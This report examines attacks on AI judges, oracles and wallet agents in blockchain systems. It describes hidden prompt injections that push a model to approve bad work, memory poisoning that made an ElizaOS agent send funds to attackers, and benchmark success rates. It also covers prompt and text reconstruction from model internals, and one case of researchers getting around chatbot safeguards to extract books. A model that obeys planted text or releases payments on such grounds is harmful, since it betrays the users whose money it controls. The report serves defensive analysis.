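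Chat models receive labels that mark which text came from the developer, the user or a tool, and developers train them to be less likely to follow commands in a tool's output. This does not guarantee that a model will ignore such commands, because it processes the labels as input along with the rest of the text. A strict rule against following outside instructions would not suit the escrow, because the client's brief is outside text and the model has to follow its requirements for length and subject.

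### From the freelancer's file to the payout

Suppose the freelancer writes 300 careless words instead of the 1,500 the client ordered. The freelancer then adds a message at the bottom of the page, in white letters on a white background, telling any AI reviewer that the work has already passed review and that the only valid answer is yes. The client opens the link and sees only a short, poor guide.

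In the GenLayer version, the contract's code extracts the page's text before adding it to the prompt. This removes the text's colour, so the hidden passage looks like any other paragraph. Without the passage, the model might give "yes" a probability of 2 percent. If the passage raises this to 60 percent, the model will usually answer yes.

The other validators fetch the same page, so their models read the same passage before they vote. If enough of them also answer yes, the contract orders the payment, even though no software has malfunctioned and no one has stolen a key. The payment becomes final unless the client notices and appeals in time.

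A wallet agent that reads the same page is open to more attacks. An attacker could use the passage to instruct it to release the money, and also to send the rest of its balance to a new address. The escrow contract can only pay the freelancer or keep the money, so the loss is capped at 1,000 dollars.

### Four places to plant text

The simplest route for prompt injection is user text, such as the freelancer's note or a chat message to a wallet agent, which goes straight to the model. The second route is fetched web pages, where an attack is easier to hide because a web server can send one page to people and another to software.

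Text on the blockchain is a third route for injection. Anyone can create a token, give it almost any name and send it unasked to someone else's address. A wallet agent that lists its holdings will read the name. Governance proposals, on which a project's token holders vote, also contain free text by their authors, and an agent that summarises proposals or votes on them has to read it. Nobody can delete such text from the chain. Patlan and colleagues include blockchain data among the routes for indirect injection, but they do not report a separate success rate for token names or proposals.

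The fourth route is an agent's stored memory. An attacker who breaks into the database can edit the memory directly, but even without that access, an attacker can send the agent a message that it will store and read again later, perhaps while working for someone else. Contracts usually have no memory of this kind, except those that reuse a stored explanation in a later prompt.

### Wallet agents with false memories

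Patlan and colleagues tried several of these routes on ElizaOS, an open-source framework for building wallet agents. They connected an agent to a wallet and an account on the social network X, then replied to one of its posts with an undisguised request for 0.001 ether, about two dollars at the time. The agent sent the money, first on a test network and then on Ethereum's main network. ElizaOS keeps signing keys away from the model, and this protection worked as intended, but the attacker didn't need the key because the model could order a payment without seeing it.

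The researchers then marked all posts from X as data and warned the model not to obey instructions in them. This stopped the simple request, but they got around it by sending the agent a message on the chat service Discord. The message contained a fake conversation history and ended with a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered the question and stored the whole message. When a user on X later asked for a transfer, the agent sent the funds to the attacker's address. The researchers ran this second attack on a test network.

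The researchers built CrAIBench to measure how often such attacks work. It simulates blockchain tasks such as transferring tokens, trading and voting on proposals. The main test used 135 tasks and 564 attacks. The hostile text was in material that the agent fetched in one condition and in the agent's memory in the other. The table combines the three groups of tasks, weighted by the number of attacks in each.

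| Model | Fetched text, standard prompt | Fetched text, security warning | Memory, standard prompt | Memory, security warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 59% | 58% | 93% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 29% | 95% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% | 78% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2% | 1% | 75% | 51% |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The gap between the columns is more informative. Claude Sonnet 3.7 almost always ignored hostile instructions in fetched text, but followed the same instructions three times out of four when they were presented as part of its own history.

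Part of this gap may come from the test's design. In a sample transcript from the paper, the retrieved memory appears in a message labelled as the user's, and models are trained to give user messages more weight than tool outputs. The researchers also placed the false memories in the prompt themselves, so the rates apply to an agent whose memory is already corrupted and don't measure how hard it is for an attacker to corrupt it.

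A third version of the prompt told agents to ask the user for confirmation before any transaction. It reduced the success rate of memory attacks on GPT-4o to 48 percent, but the model completed only 25 of the 135 tasks when nobody was attacking, down from 122. The simulation probably had no user who could confirm. Training worked better. An open model from Alibaba, trained on examples that included memory attacks, followed 1.7 percent of the attacks in a simpler set of tasks, down from 85.1 percent before the training. The researchers did not report a test against attackers who knew about the training.

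### One dishonest oracle among four

An experiment on Hyperledger Fabric, a type of blockchain that only approved members can use, comes closer to an AI oracle. In *Decentralized Intent-Based Multi-Robot Task Planner with LLM Oracles on Hyperledger Fabric*, Keramat, Salimi and Westerlund (2026) asked four models from different companies to turn a plain-language request into a list of steps for factory robots. They gave one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an extra instruction to always photograph the object. The test covered 30 requests and involved no money or real robots.

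For each pair of plans, the system finds the longest list of steps that appears in both in the same order, and divides its length by the length of the longer plan to get a similarity score. Suppose the three honest models produce the same five-step plan and the fourth model adds a sixth step, taking a photograph. The hostile plan shares five of its six steps with each honest plan, so their similarity is 5/6, or 0.83. Adding up each plan's similarities, including its similarity to itself, gives an honest plan 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.83 = 3.83 points and the hostile plan 1 + 3 × 5/6 = 3.5. The system multiplies each total by the model's reputation, the average of its past totals, and picks the plan with the highest result.

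The method detected the hostile plans, and the reputation of the model that produced them fell over the 30 requests. Two common ways of comparing texts, by vocabulary and by general meaning, barely detected the difference because the order of steps has little effect on their results.

The hostile instruction was in the system prompt, which the model's operator writes and models are trained to follow. The experiment therefore represents one corrupt operator among four and does not measure resistance to injection. If the instruction had been in the user's request, all four models would have received it. If three had followed it, the scores would have reversed, with 3.83 points for each plan with the photograph and 3.5 for the one correct plan. The system would then have chosen a hostile plan and lowered the reputation of the only model that had resisted.

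### Consensus statements with one hostile participant

The escrow gives its model one narrow question and no tools, and neither experiment tests that setup. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) is the nearest match. It studied models that read the opinions of a small group and write a statement of the group's shared view. The opinions came from a 2023 British experiment in which groups of about five people answered questions such as whether Scotland should leave the United Kingdom. Gudiño-Rosero replaced one opinion in each group with an attack and checked whether the statement changed between agreement, disagreement and ambiguity.

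The test used 62 questions and seven small models, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 Nano. Gudiño-Rosero kept only cases where the model had matched the group's majority before the attack, which left about 35,500 comparisons. When the attack argued for agreement, 58 percent of disagreeing statements and 79 percent of ambiguous ones switched to agreement. Attacks arguing for disagreement worked less often, switching 35 percent of agreeing statements and 49 percent of ambiguous ones. Plain orders were among the most effective attacks and worked better than emotional appeals, invented experts or false statistics.

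If the same pattern held for the escrow, a freelancer whose work was nearly good enough would find it easier to sway the model than one who submitted 300 careless words, and a freelancer pushing for a yes might do better than a client pushing for a no. However, the models were small, and answering a question about public opinion differs from judging a piece of writing.

Gudiño-Rosero then tested defences on Llama 3.1 8B. A language model used as a detector found 99.3 percent of the attacks and flagged no genuine opinions. The system deleted the flagged text, but the share of wrong statements fell only from 57.9 to 47.7 percent. Since hardly any hostile text remained, most of the remaining errors probably came from the model's failure to follow the majority. That failure may also explain some of the original 57.9 percent. Each attack also erased a real opinion, which can change the balance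 in a group of five even if the attack does not affect the model's output.

Further steps reduced errors more than the detector did. Rewriting each opinion as a short structured summary cut the error rate to 41.6 percent, and training the model to count the opinions before writing cut it to 20.2 percent. The complete system also changed about 15 percent of statements when there was no attack. The detector's near-perfect score comes from a fixed set of 40 attack texts, and Gudiño-Rosero warns that attackers can study any published detector and write text that gets past it.

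### How often current models obey planted text

The leading models of 2026 resist injection far better than these small ones. Most of the evidence comes from tests of general-purpose agents that use tools, browse or write code, so it applies most directly to wallet agents. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes figures Anthropic published in July for the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts on an external benchmark of indirect injection.

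| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

The choice of model matters a good deal. A single prompt injection attempt on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2 percent of the time. Attacks were ten times as likely to succeed within 15 attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol, released the same year, as on Opus 5. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 described that model as the company's most robust yet on the external benchmark.

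*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to trick 13 leading models. About 3 percent of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked across several model families, so a vote among validators running different models may not stop them. However, 95 attacks that worked on the open model Qwen failed on every closed model, so practicing on an open model does not always help an attacker.

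The environment in which a model runs can affect its resistance to prompt injection as much as the model itself does. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8 percent of single attempts succeeded, and attackers had got through in 78.6 percent of cases by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the figure at 200 attempts was 57.1 percent.

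These results also show that retries help the freelancer, but less than the earlier arithmetic suggested, because it treated attempts as independent. If each attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 98 percent of the time. The measured rate was still below 80 percent after 200 attempts, so nearly all attempts must have failed in some scenarios. The gap is smaller for Opus 5, where 15 independent attempts at 0.2 percent each would give a rate of about 3 percent, and the measured rate was 2.0 percent.

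### Attackers who adapt

Many experiments use a fixed list of attack texts, which can make a model look safer than it is because a real attacker can change the text after each failure. *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025) revised attacks step by step, guided only by the target model's replies. The success rate rose from 23.2 to 75.0 percent against GPT-4o and from 26.8 to 62.5 percent against Claude Sonnet 3.7. In CrAIBench, Sonnet 3.7 followed only 2 percent of the injections in fetched text. The tasks were different, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the low CrAIBench figure is weak evidence that the model could withstand an attacker who keeps revising the text.

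Newer models are harder to attack with automated methods. According to *Climbing the Hill* (2026), two earlier programs that learn to write injections by trial and error found no successful attacks against leading models, so they had nothing to learn from and could not improve. *Climbing the Hill* names one reported exception, an internal OpenAI system called GPT-Red. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, gives a success rate for adaptive attacks on coding tasks of 0.41 percent against that model, compared with 2.09 percent against Opus 4.8. Human attackers still succeed, as the public competition showed.

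Attackers can easily test attacks in advance when a contract's prompt is public, as the previous section explained for oracles. A wallet agent, by contrast, may hide its prompt and tools.

### A contract with one question and no tools

These rates are hard to apply to the escrow because most tests of leading models count harmful actions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recurring public contest, run by the security company Gray Swan, in which people try to make agents leak private data, destroy files or make unintended payments. A contract that sends its model one question and gives it no tools prevents most of these actions, because the model cannot choose another recipient and has no inbox or files to leak.

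However, the freelancer needs only a "yes", which is an ordinary answer. A model that has learned to refuse suspicious payments may not detect anything suspicious in approving a product guide. Document-processing tests suggest that this kind of attack is much easier. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) planted text in industrial documents and asked models to do tasks such as customs classification and quality inspection. The attacks succeeded in 65.1 percent of 3,000 trials. Those meant to falsify the result succeeded most often, in 74 to 97 percent of trials depending on the task.

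*LongPIBench* (2026) includes a task in which a model reviews a scientific paper, which is close to what the escrow's judge does. For at least one of its eight models, every simple attack style it lists succeeded every time. Without an attack, that model gave the attacker's preferred result only 3 percent of the time. A contract that uses a leading model should do better than the benchmark's default model, Llama 3.1 8B, which is small and old. How much better is unclear, because the low attack success rates for leading models come from a different kind of task.

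The way a contract builds its prompt may remove another protection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 resists injections in chat better than those that arrive through tools and outside content. An agent at least receives a web page labeled as tool output. A contract that pastes the page, the note and the question into a single prompt provides no such label, so the model has to infer from the wording alone which sentences come from the developer.

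The CrAIBench results on memory apply to the few contracts that store text from one case and pass it to a model in the next, and to any wallet agent that signs releases for an escrow. The Hyperledger result applies to oracles that query several models, but only when one operator is dishonest and the shared input is clean.

No published experiment appears to have attacked a live network whose contracts call language models, such as GenLayer. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) reviews 317 works and proposes a standard set of tests for agents that act on-chain. The small theft from the ElizaOS agent involved real money, but the target was a wallet agent, as in the Freysa and Bankr incidents covered later.

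An experiment on GenLayer would be cheap because its test networks give out free tokens. Researchers could deploy the escrow and submit the same inadequate guide many times, with and without planted text. The submissions without it would show how often the models approve bad work by mistake, and Gudiño-Rosero's results suggest that such mistakes could be common. The validators' individual votes would show how often the planted text fools each model and how often it fools several at once, both of which were assumptions in the jury calculation.

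## Model inversion and the reconstruction of private data

Model inversion uses a model's answer, or other numbers the model produces while computing it, to work out data its owner wanted to keep private. Unlike prompt injection, it doesn't change the answer, so a contract can pay the right person and still expose a borrower's income.

### A score with one missing number

Suppose a lending contract scores borrowers from 0 to 100 with the formula 0.5a + 0.3b + 0.2c, where a is repayment history, b is collateral and c is income, each on a scale of 0 to 100. Anyone can read a and b on the blockchain. Income is private, so an AI oracle calculates the score on its own machine and sends only the result to the contract. The contract then publishes a score of 71 for a borrower with a = 80 and b = 60. An observer subtracts the known parts,

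71 − 0.5 × 80 − 0.3 × 60 = 13,

and divides 13 by 0.2 to get c = 65. The borrower's income never appeared on the blockchain, but the observer now has it.

People often confuse this attack with three others that have different targets.

| What the attacker recovers | Common name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A private input | Model inversion, or attribute inference | The borrower's income |
| Data used to train the model | Model inversion, or training-data extraction | A passage from the confidential contracts used to tune the escrow's judge |
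| Hidden instructions | Prompt recovery | A wallet agent's secret spending rules |
| The model itself | Model extraction | The weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 |

Research papers also use "model inversion" for more than one kind of attack. *Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) applies the term to recovering training data, whereas papers on language models often use it for recovering a prompt.

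Model extraction is easy when the model is this simple. If the lender kept the weights secret but let people submit test cases, the model would return scores of 50, 30 and 20 for the inputs (100, 0, 0), (0, 100, 0) and (0, 0, 100), which are the weights times 100. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) describes the same method for logistic regression, a common model for yes-or-no predictions. Large neural networks have too many weights for this, so an attacker usually trains a new model to imitate their answers.

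### From a confidence score to a face

Fredrikson and colleagues introduced the term "model inversion" in research on a medical model that helps doctors choose treatments based on a patient's genes and background. According to *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017), the attack worked when the sensitive input had only a few possible values. An attacker can then try each value and keep the one that best fits the model's known output.

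A photograph has too many possible values to try them all. In 2015, Fredrikson and colleagues instead used the confidence score that many models report with each answer. The attacker gives a face recognition model a random image and reads its confidence that the image shows, say, Alice. The attacker then changes the pixels slightly, keeps the changes that raise the confidence, and repeats. Eventually the image looks recognisably like Alice, though the attacker never had a photo of her. Newer attacks search only among realistic faces from an image generator. *Robust Privacy* (2026) cites attacks that work without the score, by making small changes to an image and noting when the predicted name changes.

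Published defences against these attacks look stronger in tests than they are. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) made two simple changes to a standard attack, replacing the formula that measures its progress and making its steps ten times as large. A separate model then judged whether each reconstructed face showed the right person. The success rate rose from 10.5 to 69.2 percent against a defence called NegLS, and from 82.3 to 96.9 percent against a model with no defence. The rate also depended on the judge. For one model, using a different judge on the same images raised it from 43.0 to 90.1 percent.

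The attacker in these tests has a complete copy of the model. An AI oracle that lets anyone verify its answers by rerunning the model must also make a complete copy available to everyone, including attackers. This lets users check the operator's work, but it makes the model's training data easier to attack.

### Text from embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Many AI systems store embeddings to search for passages on a similar subject, and a wallet agent may use them to search its memory. Some developers assume that nobody can turn the numbers back into text.

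Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested an attack that reconstructs text from the embeddings produced by commercial services. The attack uses two small language models. The first guesses the text from its embedding. The attacker sends the guess to the same embedding service, and the second model uses the difference between the two embeddings to improve the guess, up to five times. For one OpenAI service, the attack recovered 47.4 percent of short health-related instructions and 24.5 percent of general instructions word for word. The rates for a Mistral service were 31.6 and 18.5 percent. Training the attack on the OpenAI service took about two and a half days on five graphics cards.

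These texts were only 60 to 80 characters long. The health-related texts were requests to a chatbot rather than patient records, and stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" may have made them easier to guess. Elaasar and Lopes didn't measure how often names or numbers were recovered correctly, which would matter most for an agent that remembers account details. An earlier version of the attack, from 2023, recovered 92 percent of 32-token texts exactly in its best setting, but the tests differ too much to show that newer embeddings are safer.

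### Prompts from a model's internal numbers

Some projects split a large model across several machines, each of which runs a few of its layers. A machine in the middle receives hidden states instead of the prompt. Hidden states are the numbers that one layer passes to the next, with one list per token. An AI oracle could run this way on strangers' computers.

A team at Ritual, the company behind one of the blockchains described earlier, found that hidden states offer almost no privacy. *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (Thomas, Zahran et al., 2025) describes how an attacker can use them to recover a prompt one token at a time. The attacker runs the same model on every token in its vocabulary to find the one that produces the first hidden state, then keeps that token and tries every possible second token, and so on. This works because the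 models process text from left to right, so each hidden state depends only on its own token and the ones before it.

Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Because the attack guesses one token at a time, a 50-token prompt takes at most 50 × 128,000, or 6.4 million, tries. Guessing the whole prompt at once could take 128,000⁵⁰. Starting with the most likely tokens reduces the work to about 100 tries per token, and the attack then takes around two minutes. The attack exactly recovered between 99.7 and 100 percent of 1,000 prompts, depending on the model and the layer. The basic attack requires a copy of the model, which anyone can download if its weights are public.

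Thomas and colleagues broke three published privacy schemes that shuffle the hidden states before sending them to other machines. One of them is STIP, which Dria's *Towards Feasible Private Distributed LLM Inference* presents as a practical way to protect users of decentralised AI.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that the information is there to recover. Let r(s; θ) be the final hidden state for a prompt s in a model with parameters θ. For two different prompts s and s′, they study the squared distance

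h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²,

which is zero only if the two prompts produce the same state. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameters so thin that a random choice has no chance of landing on it. Since some parameters do separate the two prompts, h is not zero everywhere. Developers start training from random parameters, and the paper shows that ordinary training steps do not move the model onto the thin set. Different prompts therefore produce different final states with probability one.

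The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but real computers round numbers. Even so, the researchers compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts on several models and found no two with the same final state. Their recovery method correctly recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens each. The method needs the hidden states at every position, so recovering a prompt efficiently from the final state alone remains an open problem.

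Longer prompts are also at risk. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) reconstructed a 4,112-token medical prompt from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, scoring 86.88 out of 100 for matching tokens. GenLayer validators do not need such attacks, because they receive the whole prompt as plain text.

### Prompts from output probabilities

The probabilities a model assigns to possible next words also reveal information about its prompt. If a model begins its reply with "The" but gives "Paris" an unusually high probability, the prompt was probably about France. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) trained a second model to reconstruct the prompt from these probabilities.

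*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) improved the method by using the probabilities at many steps of the reply instead of only the first. Each step has a probability for every token in the vocabulary, which would normally be too much data. But the model calculates all of these probabilities from one much shorter hidden state, so a few thousand of them contain the same information as the full list. The new method recovered 51 percent of prompts to Llama 2 Chat exactly, compared with 23 percent for the best earlier method of this type. For requests to write code, the rate rose from 17 to 60 percent. For the newer Llama 3, it recovered about 33 percent of general prompts and 22 percent of code requests. It did much worse on system prompts, the hidden instructions from a developer.

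Most contracts publish a yes or no rather than probabilities, so an attacker needs access to the model through an API that reveals more. Nazir and colleagues rely on a setting called logit bias, which lets a customer make chosen words more likely. Suppose the most likely word has a probability of 50 percent, and adding 2 to another word's score makes the two equally likely. The second word's original probability was then 50 × e⁻², or about 6.8 percent. Removing the setting blocks this method, but *Language Model Inversion* found that an attacker who sees only text can still estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times.

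Prompt recovery matters mainly for wallet agents, since a GenLayer contract's code and a Delphi market's prompt are already public. A wallet agent's hidden prompt might include the highest price the agent will pay, which would help anyone trading against it.

### Memorised training text

Language models can repeat parts of their training data. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract copyrighted books from four commercial models in 2025. After getting around the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, they recovered 95.8 percent of the first Harry Potter book from Claude and 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1. They recovered 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3 percent from Grok 3 without having to do this. For most of the books and models they tried, they recovered 10 percent or less.

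A famous book is close to the worst case for memorisation, because many copies and quotations of it are online. Confidential contracts used to tune an escrow's judge would appear in the training data far less often, so a model might memorise less of them. But developers often tune a model repeatedly on a small set of documents, which encourages memorisation. The book experiment doesn't show which effect is stronger. It also started with the opening words of each book, and an outsider may not know how a confidential document begins.

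### What a public ledger adds

An ordinary company can delete old records, block a suspicious customer and keep other customers' queries private, but all of this is difficult on a public blockchain. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), which explain how EU privacy law applies to blockchains, warn that there is usually no practical way to delete data once it is on the chain. They also note that event logs, receipts and contract storage can contain personal data, so it is not enough to check only the transactions.

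Canton Network, a rival to Ethereum that sells privacy as a feature, points out that Ethereum transactions are visible before they run, while they wait in the queue. It also warns that variables marked "private" in a contract's code are not secret, because anyone can read the storage directly.

An attacker who wants to copy an oracle's model can use the permanent record to collect inputs and outputs that other users have paid for, then train an imitation on them. GenesisL1 (2026) advertises that anyone can inspect the history of inputs and outputs of its on-chain models, which helps with auditing but also makes the models easier to copy. If a contract stores embeddings that nobody can invert today, an attacker can also save them and try again with new methods in ten years.

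Each new query to a GenLayer contract costs only a transaction fee, and querying a model stored inside a contract costs nothing because anyone can copy the model. *ML2SC* (2024) describes an earlier project that put models in contracts partly to give the public free access to them.

The checks that make AI answers more trustworthy can also expose private text to more parties. In GenLayer, five validators may send the client's brief to five AI companies, and an appeal brings in more validators and possibly more companies. If the creator of a Delphi market pasted a private email into the prompt as evidence, anyone who checked the settlement receipt could read it.

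### Hashes of guessable values

Developers sometimes try to protect a value by publishing only its hash. An attacker can't run the hash function backwards but can guess the value and check whether its hash matches. Suppose the lending contract stores the hash of a borrower's annual income, a whole number from 0 to 999,999 dollars. The attacker can hash all one million possible values and look for a match, which takes a laptop about a second.

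The solution is to add a salt, a long random number, to the income before hashing. A 128-bit salt has 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible values. A computer trying a trillion per second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all, and it would have to repeat this for each possible income.

The salt has to stay secret. Websites often store password salts next to the hashes, but if a contract did this, the attacker could include the salt in each guess and still finish in a second. The EDPB says unsalted hashes are generally not enough to protect personal data on a public blockchain, and that people should keep the salt off the chain. Once they delete the salt and the original data, nobody should be able to link the hash to a person, provided no copy has leaked and the hash function remains secure.

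A salted hash lets the borrower later prove which income they committed to by revealing the income and the salt. But revealing them to the contract makes both public, and the contract can't calculate a credit score from the hash alone.

### What zero-knowledge proofs can hide

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. The borrower could publish a salted hash of their income, calculate the score on their own computer and send the contract the score with a proof. The contract would check that the borrower used the agreed formula and the income behind the hash, without ever receiving the income. The lender could also keep the weights secret by publishing a hash of them and proving that it used the same weights for everyone.

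Midnight's *End-to-end architecture* describes a blockchain in which private data stays on the user's device and the network checks a proof. Observers can still see which contract the user called, which of its functions ran and any data that the function makes public.

The proof hides everything except the output, but in the loan example an observer who knows a and b can still calculate the income of 65 from the score of 71. The proof even helps the observer a little, because it guarantees that the score is exact. The outputs from three well-chosen test cases also still expose secret weights.

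Someone also has to run the model on the private data to make the proof. A borrower can calculate a three-term formula on a phone, but most people can't run a large language model at home. If a company runs it for them, the company sees their data. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* describes zero-knowledge proofs as still infeasible for large models, so for now the proofs suit small scoring models better than the escrow's judge. Enclaves can run larger models on private data, but attackers have broken them in other ways, which the next section covers.

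### Which contracts have something to hide

GenLayer's *Prompt Injection* says that its contracts "exclusively interact with public data", which reduces risks such as data leakage. This is true if the inputs, the code and the prompt are all public and the validators use general-purpose models, because an attacker then has little to reconstruct.

However, GenLayer's statement describes how people should use the network, and nothing stops them from using it differently. A client might put an unreleased product's features in the brief because the freelancer needs them. A freelancer might submit a link to a document that anyone with the link can open, and putting that link in a transaction makes the document public. Neither leak requires model inversion. The statement is good advice for developers, but it doesn't protect users who don't know about it.

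Inversion matters for contracts that depend on secrets, such as private inputs. Chainlink's *What Are Private Smart Contracts?* promotes contracts that check a person's identity or creditworthiness without putting their passport or bank statements on the blockchain. These contracts most resemble the loan example, and their developers should ask what each published answer reveals about the hidden document.

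Other systems depend on private weights, such as an oracle with a fraud detector that criminals would like to study, or a wallet agent with a profitable trading model. The agent's trades are public, so competitors can try to imitate it without querying it. Models inside contracts, like those on GL1F, have public weights, so attackers have nothing to extract. The last group of systems uses models tuned on confidential data, such as an escrow judge trained on past disputes.

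None of the experiments above attacked a live blockchain system, and there appears to be no well-documented real case of model inversion against one. This is weak evidence of safety, because someone can calculate a borrower's income from public records without leaving a trace, unlike a thief who drains a wallet and leaves a public transaction.

### What the defences cost

The simplest defence is to publish less. If the lending contract rounds the score to the nearest whole number, an observer learns only that the income is between 62.5 and 67.5. Rounding to the nearest ten widens the range to between 35 and 85, but the lender can no longer distinguish a score of 66 from one of 74. If the contract publishes only whether the score is at least 70, the observer learns only whether the income is at least 60.

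Repeated answers undo much of this protection. Suppose the contract checks the loan again whenever the collateral changes in value, and the answer switches from yes to no when b falls from 57 to 56. The first answer means that 40 + 17.1 + 0.2c is at least 70, so c is at least 64.5. The second means that 40 + 16.8 + 0.2c is below 70, so c is below 66. If incomes are whole numbers on this scale, the observer can conclude that c is 65 from two yes-or-no answers, without sending a query.

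Limits on queries have a similar gap. A per-account limit does little on a public blockchain, where anyone can open more accounts. A per-borrower limit works better, but an attacker could use up the allowance and prevent the real borrower from getting a loan. Limiting new queries also doesn't stop an attacker from reading the answers already on the chain.

Differential privacy adds random noise so that one person's data has only a small effect on the result. Changing that data may multiply the probability of any output by at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. Income can change the loan score by up to 20 points, so a standard method adds noise with a typical size of 20/ε points. With ε = 1, our borrower with a true score of 71 would fall below the cutoff of 70 about 48 percent of the time, and a borrower with a true score of 90 would be refused 18 percent of the time. The noise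 averages out if the contract publishes many scores for the same person, so the lender must limit how many it publishes.

A contract can't easily generate this noise itself. GenVM's fixed random seed is public, so an observer could calculate the noise and subtract it. The oracle would have to add the noise before sending the score, and borrowers would have to trust that it did.

Differential privacy suits training data better, because a model learns from many people and can still be useful if it learns little from each. But in the medical research that gave model inversion its name, adding enough noise to stop the attack could have made treatment less effective and put patients at risk. *No Free Lunch Theorem for Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference* (2024) studies the same trade-off between privacy and usefulness for prompts. For example, if the escrow's client replaced confidential details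 in the brief with random words, the judge would check the guide against the wrong brief.

Adding noise to the hidden states has not worked well either. Dong and colleagues tried it along with three other defences, and none stopped their attack without making the model much less useful. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that their method still recovers the exact prompt as long as the noise is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates. In *Hidden No More*, Pal and colleagues (2025) at Ritual describe a more promising defence called Cascade. It divides the tokens of a prompt among several machines so that no machine sees all the hidden states. Cascade resisted the team's own attack and earlier ones, but its users have to trust that the machines' owners don't pool what they receive.

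## How keys and other credentials leak

Model inversion reconstructs a secret from the traces it leaves. Attackers can often get the secret more easily because someone has sent it through an outside service, stored it where others can read it, or installed software that copies it. A thief who gets a signing key can take the money it controls without attacking the model.

### Who holds what

A smart contract holds no credentials. It accepts any transaction with the right signature, so its safety depends on the people and machines around it keeping their credentials secret.

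| Credential | Who can read it | What a thief can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| API key of a validator or oracle | The operator, anyone who controls the operator's machine, the AI provider | Run models at the operator's expense |
| Validator's signing key | The operator, anyone who controls the machine | Vote in the validator's name |
| Oracle's signing key | The oracle's operator, anyone who controls the machine | Send the contract any answer |
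| Wallet agent's signing key or recovery phrase | The agent's host and any software running beside it | Move everything in the account |
| Session token | The program that uses it and the service that issued it | Act as the logged-in user until it expires |
| Operator's login to a server or dashboard | The operator and any staff who share it | Give the agent orders, or read the keys above |

The company that issues an API key can restrict or cancel it. A signing key gives full control to whoever holds it, so Algithami compares it to a bearer asset, like cash. *SoK* (Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI agents for blockchains, notes that the tasks people give these agents often require access to users' private keys. The theft from the agent AIXBT, described in the next section, shows that a login can be just as valuable.

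GenLayer's validators run contracts written by strangers, so they need to keep their API keys away from contract code. GenLayer's *GenVM Components Overview* describes a separate process that holds the settings for connecting to AI providers. A contract sends this process a prompt and receives an answer, so a malicious contract can't read the keys directly.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports that victims of credential theft have faced cloud bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that stolen credentials are sold on underground markets. A thief with a validator's API key can also use up the validator's quota, leaving it unable to query its model. If this happened to three of five validators at once, the vote could fail, and the escrow's client could collect a refund after the deadline.

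Many leaks come from carelessness. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) found 1,748 working credentials exposed on public websites, and more than 16 percent were for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. If a web page calls a model directly, the developer has to put the API key in the page, where any visitor can find it.

### Why a contract's storage hides nothing

A variable marked "private" is not secret, so it is an unsafe place to store an API key. In Solidity, the main language for Ethereum contracts, the label only stops other contracts from reading the variable.

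Ethereum divides a contract's storage into numbered slots of 32 bytes, and Solidity fills them in the order the code declares the variables. If the private variable comes first, its value is in slot 0, and anyone can read that slot from a node for free. Solidity stores longer text in slots whose position depends on a hash, which anyone can calculate. GenVM also reads storage by address and slot.

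Validators need this access because each one has to run the contract on the same data. Encrypting the API key wouldn't protect it, because the contract would need a decryption key, which would also have to be in storage or arrive in a public transaction. Overwriting the variable doesn't help either, because the transaction that first stored the key remains in the blockchain's history.

Some contracts read websites that require a login. GenVM supports web requests signed under the RFC 9421 standard. If the website also supports this, it can recognise a validator by its signature, and the contract doesn't need a password.

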